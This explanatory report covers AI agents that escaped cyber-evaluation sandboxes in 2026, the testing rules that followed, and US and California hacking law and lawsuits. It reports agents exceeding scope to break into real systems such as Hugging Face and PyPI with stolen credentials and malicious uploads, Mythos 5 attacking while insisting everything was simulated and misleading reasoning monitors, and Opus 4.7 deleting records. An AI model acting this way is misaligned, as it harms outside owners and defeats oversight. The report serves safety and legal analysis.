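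In July, Anthropic first explained the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had been told that there was no internet access, so they mistook the real systems for part of the simulation. If this fully explained the incidents, accurate prompts would solve most of the problem.

Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, admitting that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the PyPI run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might be real, but attacked about as much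 as before. It gave up its original plan only when the edited transcript stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the reruns.

Opus 4.7 responded better. It attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The UK institute reached a similar view of its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. A simulation can't establish what a model would do to a real target, because the model may correctly believe that no real people are involved. The researchers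 still recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated.

### Emerging rules for hazardous tests

The most detailed rules so far come from a developer, Anthropic. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, lists practices for every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Irregular, OpenAI, METR and the UK institute have each addressed some of the same issues.

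Anthropic wants every prompt to include a written scope that lists the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Testers should phrase the limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description can turn out to be false. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved.

Instructions in the prompt may not be enough to keep an agent within scope. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before a harmful step, it stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The runs that went wrong lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start may have little effect by the end. A written scope is still useful, partly because a monitor needs one to judge whether the agent has gone outside it.

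Test environments now have no internet access by default. Anthropic allows one outside connection, to the model itself, and asks testers to verify the setup before every evaluation. It also asks them to tell the model to try to escape before the real test begins, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. METR's evaluation software also starts each test environment without internet access, according to METR's *Isolation Levels*. However, the software's ordinary setting lets network access vary by task, and the stricter setting applies only if somebody chooses it.

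Before July, the AI Security Institute had a protocol that treated network access as one of three things to isolate, and it used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. The cyber ranges were its riskiest tests, but they were exempt, so the written standard didn't help there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open network access is no longer the institute's standard for such tests.

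The rules on credentials are less thorough. Anthropic asks testers to keep the access keys for its models outside the test environment, which protects Anthropic. But the July cases also involved credentials that agents took from strangers or left exposed in public, and Anthropic's practices don't cover those. OpenAI has listed credential handling as a subject for its own review.

Anthropic also asks for continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. When the company tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that could block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Some that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case because they were misled by Mythos 5's repeated claims that everything was simulated. Such claims are less likely to obscure a record of connections to outside addresses.

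When a run leaves its scope, the monitor should end it and alert a person. Testers should probably also give the agent a reliable way to quit, a stop condition that Anthropic's list lacks. In the January case, the model broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

The largest gap is in notifying the owners of affected systems. Anthropic's practices for testers do not require them to tell an owner that an agent has entered a system, and set no deadline for doing so. OpenAI has promised to set clearer notification procedures, and Irregular wants testers to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. Two of the companies that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, so owners may depend entirely on the tester to learn that they have been hacked.

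### Who is writing the rules, and whether they bind

Much of the rest has still only been promised. On 4 August OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing and bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers within weeks. Irregular promised an open white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI intends to contribute to it. The AI Security Institute published an update on its security changes on 1 October. On 12 October it set out which technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry on them.

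None of this is law. Anthropic's practices come closest to binding anyone, because the company resumed outside cyber evaluations only with them in place and can withhold its models from a tester that refuses to follow them. Anthropic says it also follows them when it tests its own models, but nobody can enforce that, and it can change them at any time. The practices also give the developer more say over its outside testers. A tester that wants internet access for an unreleased model must now work out with Anthropic whether it can reliably detect and halt a run that strays. That precaution is sensible, but it would be better handled by a body with no interest in the result.

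Hacking law binds testers, though it was not written to guide how evaluations are run. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) advises companies to record, before each test with reduced safeguards, what risks they considered, how they planned to contain the model and who approved the decision. The three lawyers recommend this chiefly because such a record could help a company defend itself against a charge of recklessness.

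## How US federal hacking law treats security tests

The statute behind that advice is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law. Congress passed it in 1986, and it makes no special provision for security tests. Whether a test is lawful depends, as with any other entry into a computer, on who went in, whether the owner had agreed, what the person intended and what harm followed.

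Human testers can usually settle those points before they start. Two of them are harder to settle with AI agents, because the software may choose which computer to enter and the Act mostly punishes people who meant to get in. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to legislate.

### The offences and the right to sue

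Section 1030(a)(2) of the federal criminal code applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. A tester can commit this offence without damaging anything. For most purposes the machine must be a "protected computer", but the U.S. Code defines that term to include any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, even one abroad. In practice this covers almost everything connected to the internet.

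Section 1030(a)(5) contains three further offences, which deal with damage.

| Provision | Conduct | Mental state for the damage | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional access, without authorisation or beyond it, that obtains information | No damage needed | 1 year; 5 in some cases, such as hacking for commercial gain |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Intentional | 1 year; 10 in serious cases; more for serious injury or death |
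| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Reckless | 1 year; 5 in serious cases |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | None, but there must be both damage and loss | 1 year |

Serious cases include those with losses of at least $5,000 in a year, or with damage to ten or more computers.

Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", programs or systems. Deleting records, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in one of Anthropic's tests, clearly qualifies. Copying private code without altering it probably doesn't, though it is enough for (a)(2). The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but a prosecutor could fairly argue that running the agents' own code impaired the integrity of its servers.

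Loss includes the victim's reasonable costs of investigating an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost while a service is down. A company can therefore suffer a large loss even if the intruder damaged nothing, because it still has to pay people to check for damage.

Under section 1030(g), "any person who suffers damage or loss by reason of a violation" can sue for compensation or a court order. Most plaintiffs would rely on the $5,000 loss threshold, but those who rely on it alone can recover only economic damages. Plaintiffs must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Damage to ten or more computers can increase a criminal sentence, but it isn't grounds for a civil suit. The owners of the 15 systems that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package would therefore need other grounds, such as losses that together reach $5,000.

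Congress also barred suits under the Act for the negligent design or manufacture of software. That bar would probably block a plaintiff who complained only that OpenAI had trained a model badly. A plaintiff who complained about how OpenAI ran the test would have a better chance of avoiding it, but would still have to prove a violation.

The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. This exemption could cover a test by the National Security Agency, but it doesn't mention civilian testing bodies such as the Commerce Department's centre.

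### Whose permission counts

Professional security testing is legal because the owner of the target has agreed to it. Problems start when several parties have a claim to the same system, or when the permission has limits.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, considered a rival social network, Power, that entered Facebook using the accounts of consenting users. The court held that once Facebook told Power to stop, Power needed authorisation from Facebook as well as from the users (Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). Similarly, when a security tester's client keeps data on another company's servers, the client's consent may not be enough if that company has objected. An owner can also withdraw permission during a test.

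The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) limits what counts as exceeding authorised access. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because department policy restricted why he could search the database, not whether he could enter it. It described the inquiry as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given area. A tester with a valid login would therefore probably break the Act by getting into a locked folder, but probably not by reading a permitted file for a forbidden reason. Wu notes that the Court left open whether restrictions other than credentials count as gates.

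Most public websites don't restrict access. The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. An AI agent can therefore read a company's public pages, but its operator faces legal risk if the agent logs in with a password it found.

The offences of reckless and accidental damage cover only access "without authorization". Unlike (a)(2), they don't apply to someone who had permission to use a computer but entered parts of it that were off limits to them.

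### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and had tried to block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under section 1030(a)(2) and California's equivalent law. In March 2026 a district judge relied on *Power Ventures* to grant a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

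Three appeal judges vacated the injunction on 4 August. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, their reasoning depended on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

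The panel interpreted "accessing" a computer as entering it. Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers directly, since its own servers never contacted them. The panel decided that Perplexity had not entered them through the assistant either, because the shopper was the one using that tool. The assistant itself couldn't be the intruder, because the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

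The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access.

The decision was narrow because the panel judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it expressly left aside tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as negligence). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the result might differ if a company had more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the website directly. Amazon tried again to have Perplexity's assistant barred, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

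### When the developer is also the user

Perplexity escaped liability because a user gave the agent its task and the user's computer contacted Amazon. In July, by contrast, OpenAI set the task itself and ran the agents on its own systems. If an agent's user is the one who accesses a computer, then a developer testing its own model is that user and might be liable.

OpenAI could reply that Amazon's shoppers had sent the assistant to Amazon, whereas no OpenAI employee had sent the agents to Hugging Face. *United States v. Morris* (1991) weakens this reply. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers on university, government and military networks without further direction from him. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, so a person can evidently access a computer through software that reaches it without being specifically directed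 there.

Wu proposes deciding whether an agent had permission by looking at whose task it was carrying out. Wu designed this test for commercial agents, and would presume that the company behind the agent shares its user's permission as long as the agent is doing what the user asked. In a security evaluation, the agent is carrying out the tester's task, and outsiders have given the tester no permission that could be shared. OpenAI had a customer account at Hugging Face, but that gave it no right to enter Hugging Face's internal servers.

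Wu's approach borrows from agency law, which distinguishes an employee who does the employer's work badly from one who pursues private business. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete OpenAI's task by forbidden means. That looks more like bad work than private business, which supports treating the access as OpenAI's.

Responsibility is harder to assign when two companies share a test. In the Anthropic cases, Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular ran the machines. The panel was interested in which servers made contact, which points towards Irregular, and in who directed the agent, which points towards Anthropic. A court could also find that both companies had accessed the victim's computer, or that neither had done so intentionally.

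### The recklessness argument

Some lawyers think the Act already covers careless testing. Cohen and colleagues rely on section 1030(a)(5)(B), which they say has a built-in recklessness standard. They argue that a company could be disregarding a known risk if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disables the safeguards and leaves some route to the internet. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

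There is good evidence that OpenAI acted recklessly, because it resumed testing in July even though its staff had been seeing warnings since May.

But in (a)(5)(B), recklessness concerns the damage. A prosecutor must first prove that the defendant "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", and running a dangerous test is not in itself an intentional entry into Hugging Face. The neighbouring offence, (a)(5)(C), confirms this reading, because someone who breaks in intentionally and causes damage and loss is guilty under it even without being reckless. Recklessness therefore increases the possible sentence for a person who meant to break in, but it doesn't replace that intent.

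The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit, because both help a prosecutor whose defendant intended the entry but not the harm, and OpenAI says it intended neither. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers but didn't mean to cause the damage, and the court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove that he did. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim to proceed over a remote software update that Porsche sent on purpose and that accidentally damaged a car's system.

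The argument needs a further premise to connect the company's state of mind to the entry. Lawyers have suggested several.

One argument is that the agent's intention counts as the company's. Companies already answer for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, and many of the agents recorded in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. The law professor Paul Ohm said at the Senate hearing in September that the published reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But that replacement treats the agent as a person whose intent the law can attribute to an employer, which is the point in dispute, and the Ninth Circuit has just held that an agent is a tool. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that an agent's intentions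 would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

Another possible argument is that the company knew what would happen. Criminal law often treats people as intending a result when they are practically certain that their actions will cause it. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance. Meta and Google have since disclosed intrusions of their own, so the argument is stronger against a test run today than against OpenAI's July test. California's lawsuit also challenges any claim of ignorance by alleging that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

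Still, knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from being practically certain that a particular run will end in a break-in. Irregular put the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 20,000. A single run is then almost certain to be harmless, but a company that carries out 100,000 runs should expect about five intrusions, and the chance of having none is below 1%. A prosecutor would want to judge the programme as a whole, while the defence would want to judge each run separately. The defence probably has the stronger argument, because a construction company does not intentionally kill a worker merely by knowing from experience that somebody is likely to die on a very large project.

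The remaining suggestion is wilful blindness, the rule that people cannot avoid a finding of knowledge by deliberately refusing to look. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) raises it against organisations that deploy capable agents and avoid finding out how the agents do their work. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which the firm cites, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, and that recklessness is not enough. OpenAI's failure to run its reasoning monitors on these tests could support such a claim only with evidence that staff left them off to avoid learning what the monitors would detect.

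On the published facts, the Act is a weak basis for prosecuting OpenAI. It would be a much stronger basis for prosecuting a company whose staff saw an agent inside a stranger's system and let it continue. This discourages close monitoring, because a developer that watches its tests closely will learn of an intrusion, and so risk criminal liability, sooner than one that barely watches them. The doctrine of wilful blindness corrects for this only in extreme cases.

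### Four tests compared

Four invented examples show how much depends on intent. In the first two, a bank hires an evaluator to have an agent attack three of its servers.

- Within scope: the agent attacks only those three servers.
- Straying: the agent finds a password on one of them, uses it to enter the bank's payroll system, and goes on from there into a supplier's network.
- Escape: a developer tests an agent in an environment that it believes is sealed. The agent gets out through an unknown flaw and breaks into a stranger's server.
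- Open access: a tester connects an agent to the internet and tells it to get a flag by any method that works. The agent breaks into a stranger's server.

| Test | Who accessed the system | Authorisation | Intent to enter without permission | Damage or loss | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within scope | Evaluator | Yes | No | Whatever the bank agreed to | Lawful |
| Straying | Evaluator | None for payroll or the supplier | Only if staff expected it, or saw it and let it continue | Investigation costs for both companies | Violation only if staff knew |
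| Escape | Developer | None | No, unless staff learned of it and let it continue | Victim's clean-up costs, perhaps damage | Violation unlikely |
| Open access | Tester | None | Open to argument | Victim's clean-up costs, perhaps damage | Uncertain |

Even when a test is within scope, if the bank rents its servers from a cloud company, the evaluator should check that the cloud company also permits the test. Permission to enter a server doesn't necessarily include permission to crash it, and (a)(5)(A) punishes intentional damage "without authorization", so the contract should also cover disruption.

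The bank let the evaluator into part of its network, so if the agent strays into payroll, that may count only as exceeding authorised access, which falls under (a)(2) but not under the offences of reckless or accidental damage. A court might instead treat the payroll server as a separate computer that the evaluator had no permission to enter. The supplier, by contrast, never agreed to any access. If the agent had only broken a contract term, such as by testing outside agreed hours, *Van Buren* suggests there would probably be no violation.

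Alston & Bird considers the escape, which resembles the Hugging Face case, the most challenging situation. It thinks intent would be hard to prove unless the operator had ignored warnings or disabled controls. OpenAI had done both to some extent. But the service its agents took over in June was OpenAI's own, so that takeover wasn't an intrusion into anyone else's system. By OpenAI's account, staff learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only after it was over, so they never knowingly allowed it to continue.

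Irregular's exercise raises a different problem because the simulated target shared its name with a real company. The testers intended to attack the simulated company, which they were free to do. They were mistaken about a fact, and such a mistake usually defeats a charge that requires intent.

A prosecutor would have the strongest case over the open-access test, because the tester chose to give the agent open access and wrote instructions that set no limits. Alston & Bird would ask whether those instructions made the intrusion foreseeable enough for the tester to count as a knowing participant. A staff message predicting that the agent would attack real websites could decide the case. The UK institute's test in July carried less legal risk than this example because its prompt set at least some limits on targets.

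### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

The Department of Justice announced in May 2022 that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy applies to someone who accesses a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harming anyone, and the researcher must use the findings mainly to improve the safety of that class of device or service, or of its users. A person who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act. If the section advises against a charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General, and sometimes obtain approval, before bringing it.

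The policy still appears to be in force. The department has archived the 2022 announcement, but the rules are in the Justice Manual, its handbook for prosecutors, and Johnson quoted from them as current in October 2026.

The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research fits AI evaluations badly. An evaluator wants to know what a model can do, and any flaw the agent exploits in a stranger's server is incidental. The break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, for example, was not meant to make it safer. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) adds that the defendant must have intended the conduct as good-faith research. A company whose defence is that it didn't intend the intrusion can hardly claim to have intended it as research. It would also be hard to show that a test with the safeguards off and the internet connected met the policy's condition about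 avoiding harm.

Two other rules in the policy are more useful to evaluators. Prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of access, the facts that made it unauthorised. This would make it very hard to charge a developer that discovered an intrusion only afterwards. The department has also said that, with narrow exceptions, it won't bring "exceeds authorized access" cases that depend on a contract or policy, according to SC Magazine's *DOJ won't prosecute good faith security researchers*. This gives some protection to an evaluator whose agent broke a contract term without passing a technical barrier.

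The Justice Department's policy does not give testers legal rights, and the department can change it. Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy* points out that the policy has no effect on civil claims. A company can sue a tester who has accessed its systems even if prosecutors would never bring a case, which is one reason researchers have asked for a safe harbour.

### Executive Order 14409 and enforcement so far

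Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up the voluntary, classified assessment of models, also directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing section 1030 against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer" without permission. This directive, in section 4, specifically includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for later use in a crime or other unlawful purpose.

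The order changes priorities without changing the offences. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the order relies on existing statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. The order's wording suggests that it is aimed at people who use AI as a weapon. Cohen and colleagues include it among the developments that have created new legal exposure for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards. It may well make an investigation more likely, but the word "illegally" means that a prosecutor still has to prove every element of the offence, including intent.

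Officials have shown little interest in prosecuting developers for accidents. In September, FBI director Kash Patel told Senator Hawley that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models intending to commit a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law, but did not say whether these incidents qualified. Nobody had been charged by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Leonard Bailey, who formerly headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit and helped develop its policy on good-faith research, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute.

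Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators", Mills reports. Bailey doubted that amending the Act would necessarily help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology used. Naming operators would settle who accessed the computer, but that is already the easier question when a developer tests its own model. To cover an accidental break-in, Congress would also have to lower the mental state required for the entry itself, for instance by punishing an operator who recklessly lets an agent into someone else's system.

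## The California lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion

While federal officials held back, a small non-profit that uses the courts and public advocacy to reduce risks from AI and biotechnology sued OpenAI under state law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed its complaint against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. LASST is representing itself alongside the law firm Gerstein Harrow, and seeks a court order and legal fees but no damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue AI systems.

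OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the intrusion a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". His statement gave no legal reasons, and press coverage has not reported a ruling.

### LASST's argument

The core of the case has four steps:

1. Section 502 of California's Penal Code forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing such access.
2. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission.
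3. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously.
4. OpenAI is therefore liable.

The second step is the strongest, because OpenAI could hardly argue that Hugging Face had agreed to what the agents allegedly did. In the complaint, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that the agents used leaked credentials to request access to private datasets, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose more credentials. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to controlling several clusters of servers. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code such as viruses. Hugging Face has said that the intruders accessed five customer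 datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Section 502 also suits LASST better than the federal hacking statute does. A federal plaintiff has to show that the defendant accessed the computer, so the judges in Amazon's case against Perplexity spent a long time on whose machine had contacted whose. Under section 502, causing the access is enough. OpenAI built the agents, switched off the classifiers and set the task, so LASST has a good argument on causation. But LASST would also have to show that OpenAI caused the access knowingly, because the word "knowingly" in section 502 applies to causing access as well as to accessing.

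Section 1714.46 doesn't fill that gap. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted by itself. The plaintiff still has to prove the other parts of the claim. For example, if a firm's AI agent deletes a customer's files and the customer sues for negligence, the customer has to prove that the firm was careless. Similarly, LASST has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. If OpenAI replies that nobody at the company knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, it is denying part of LASST's case, not blaming the AI.

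LASST could answer that this is the forbidden excuse in other words, since OpenAI was ignorant only because the agents acted on their own. This argument has some merit, and no court has yet decided how broadly the section applies. But California's legislature could have provided that an AI's knowledge counts as its developer's, and it didn't do so in the words LASST quotes.

### What OpenAI knew

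LASST has two ways to prove knowledge. It alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered without permission, and that employees or officers caused the entry "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The evidence about the agents is strong. LASST cites METR's finding that some of them reasoned that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". Attributing those thoughts to the company is harder, and the law on that question is as unsettled in California as it is at the federal level.

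The evidence about the staff is weaker. Under California's Penal Code, acting "knowingly" requires knowing the relevant facts, but not knowing that the act is illegal. Here, staff would have to have known that agents were entering, or were about to enter, somebody else's computer. By 7 July, when testing resumed, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had reached the internet in May and had taken over an internal service in June. No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the entry into Hugging Face while it was happening.

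LASST also points to attacks that came to light after July, including a May attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. LASST uses them to argue that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again. The attacks could also help prove knowledge, but only if staff had learned of the May attack before restarting the tests in July.

California later sued over the same intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems, but does not settle which. The distinction could decide LASST's case, because staff who ignored clear signs of attacks on outsiders may have been wilfully blind, while staff who missed them were at most careless. The state also writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its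 loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report instead describes staff stopping the runs after an internal alert and then finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

So far the public has only OpenAI's explanation of why staff let the testing continue. A lawsuit is a good way to resolve such questions, because LASST can demand internal messages and question employees under oath if the case survives OpenAI's first objections.

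### Whether LASST may sue

Section 502 gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, and Hugging Face has not sued under it. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing, for "structural reasons". The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face and that the two companies publicly praised each other after the intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did ask OpenAI for the agents' complete records and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

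LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of another statute, in this case section 502. Private plaintiffs can't recover damages under the law, which helps explain why LASST hasn't asked for any.

A private plaintiff must still have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it has given three briefings on the intrusion to audiences including regulators and civil society groups, and that these took dozens of staff hours from its other projects.

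This is a more serious argument than it may sound. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer after the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. The court required that the group be pursuing a genuine mission that it already had, and that the costs be separate from the costs of suing. (LASST would have a harder time in federal court. The US Supreme Court held in 2024, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, that a group can't give itself standing by spending money to oppose what the defendant did.)

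OpenAI can object that informing people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work, so LASST diverted no resources. It can also argue that LASST spent some of the hours preparing for the lawsuit. LASST's time records will matter, and the result is hard to predict.

If LASST won on standing, it would face a new difficulty, because section 1714.46 covers harm "to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face, but LASST's loss came from its own decision to respond. OpenAI could argue that its AI did not cause that loss.

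If LASST can't prove knowledge, it could still win on its claim that OpenAI's practices were "unfair". LASST argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the harms of its own unsafe decisions, and contrasts this with a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence. California courts disagree about what "unfair" means in cases like this. Some weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness, which would let a judge ask directly whether OpenAI needed to run these tests without live monitoring. Others require the plaintiff to point to a policy the legislature has already adopted.

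### What a court order would change

LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through AI agents that it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Whitmer told Lotz that such an order could push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

The order would have little direct effect on evaluations, because section 502 already forbids the same conduct. The order would let the court punish a violation as contempt, and OpenAI would find it harder to claim surprise a second time. However, it repeats the word "knowingly", so another escape that nobody noticed might not breach it. It also doesn't mention isolation, monitoring, authority to restart a run, or telling the owners of affected systems. Since it covers every agent OpenAI develops, it could matter more for agents that customers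 use than for the few run in tests.

An order that listed specific precautions would do more. A judge could require OpenAI to keep the changes it announced after the intrusion unless the court allowed it to drop them. LASST's request for "any other relief" the court thinks proper could cover such an order, but the judge would have to write technical rules for a fast-changing field.

The state's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, faces fewer legal obstacles. It combines the Unfair Competition Law with a claim of public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. The Attorney General doesn't have to show a personal loss to have standing. The nuisance claim concerns the danger of OpenAI's testing in general, so the state probably won't have to prove that an employee knew about a particular break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered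 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. Pusateri replied that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Other plaintiffs want to restrict development itself. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, with Whitmer and Gerstein Harrow among their lawyers. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on that request by 13 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations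 of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face intrusion, but a freeze would go far beyond fixing how developers run hacking tests.

### Liability as an alternative to supervision

LASST is trying to apply a statute about deliberate hacking to an accident. Legislators could instead make developers pay for the damage their agents do, regardless of what anyone knew. Liu reports that Senator Hawley summarised this idea as "if you break it, you pay for it" at the Senate hearing the day after LASST sued.

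Paul Ohm, the law professor who testified there, thought that existing negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws might cover some of these cases, but expected the rulings to be confusing. He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a victim needs to prove only that the defendant caused the harm, not fault or intent. His proposal covers physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably fall outside it unless Congress counted a site that hosts AI models as critical infrastructure, though Hawley's version would cover the intrusion.

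Strict liability has an advantage over a list of required precautions because a developer that will pay for any escape has a reason to look for flaws that nobody has listed. An inspector with a checklist might well have missed the unknown flaws that the agents used in July. Strict liability would also weaken the incentive that hacking law now gives developers not to monitor their agents, because a developer that missed an intrusion would still pay for the damage.

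A penalty deters a developer only if it is large enough to matter. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so times that OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the total would be about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer separately would produce a far larger sum. A company racing its competitors may accept even a large penalty as a cost of releasing a model first.

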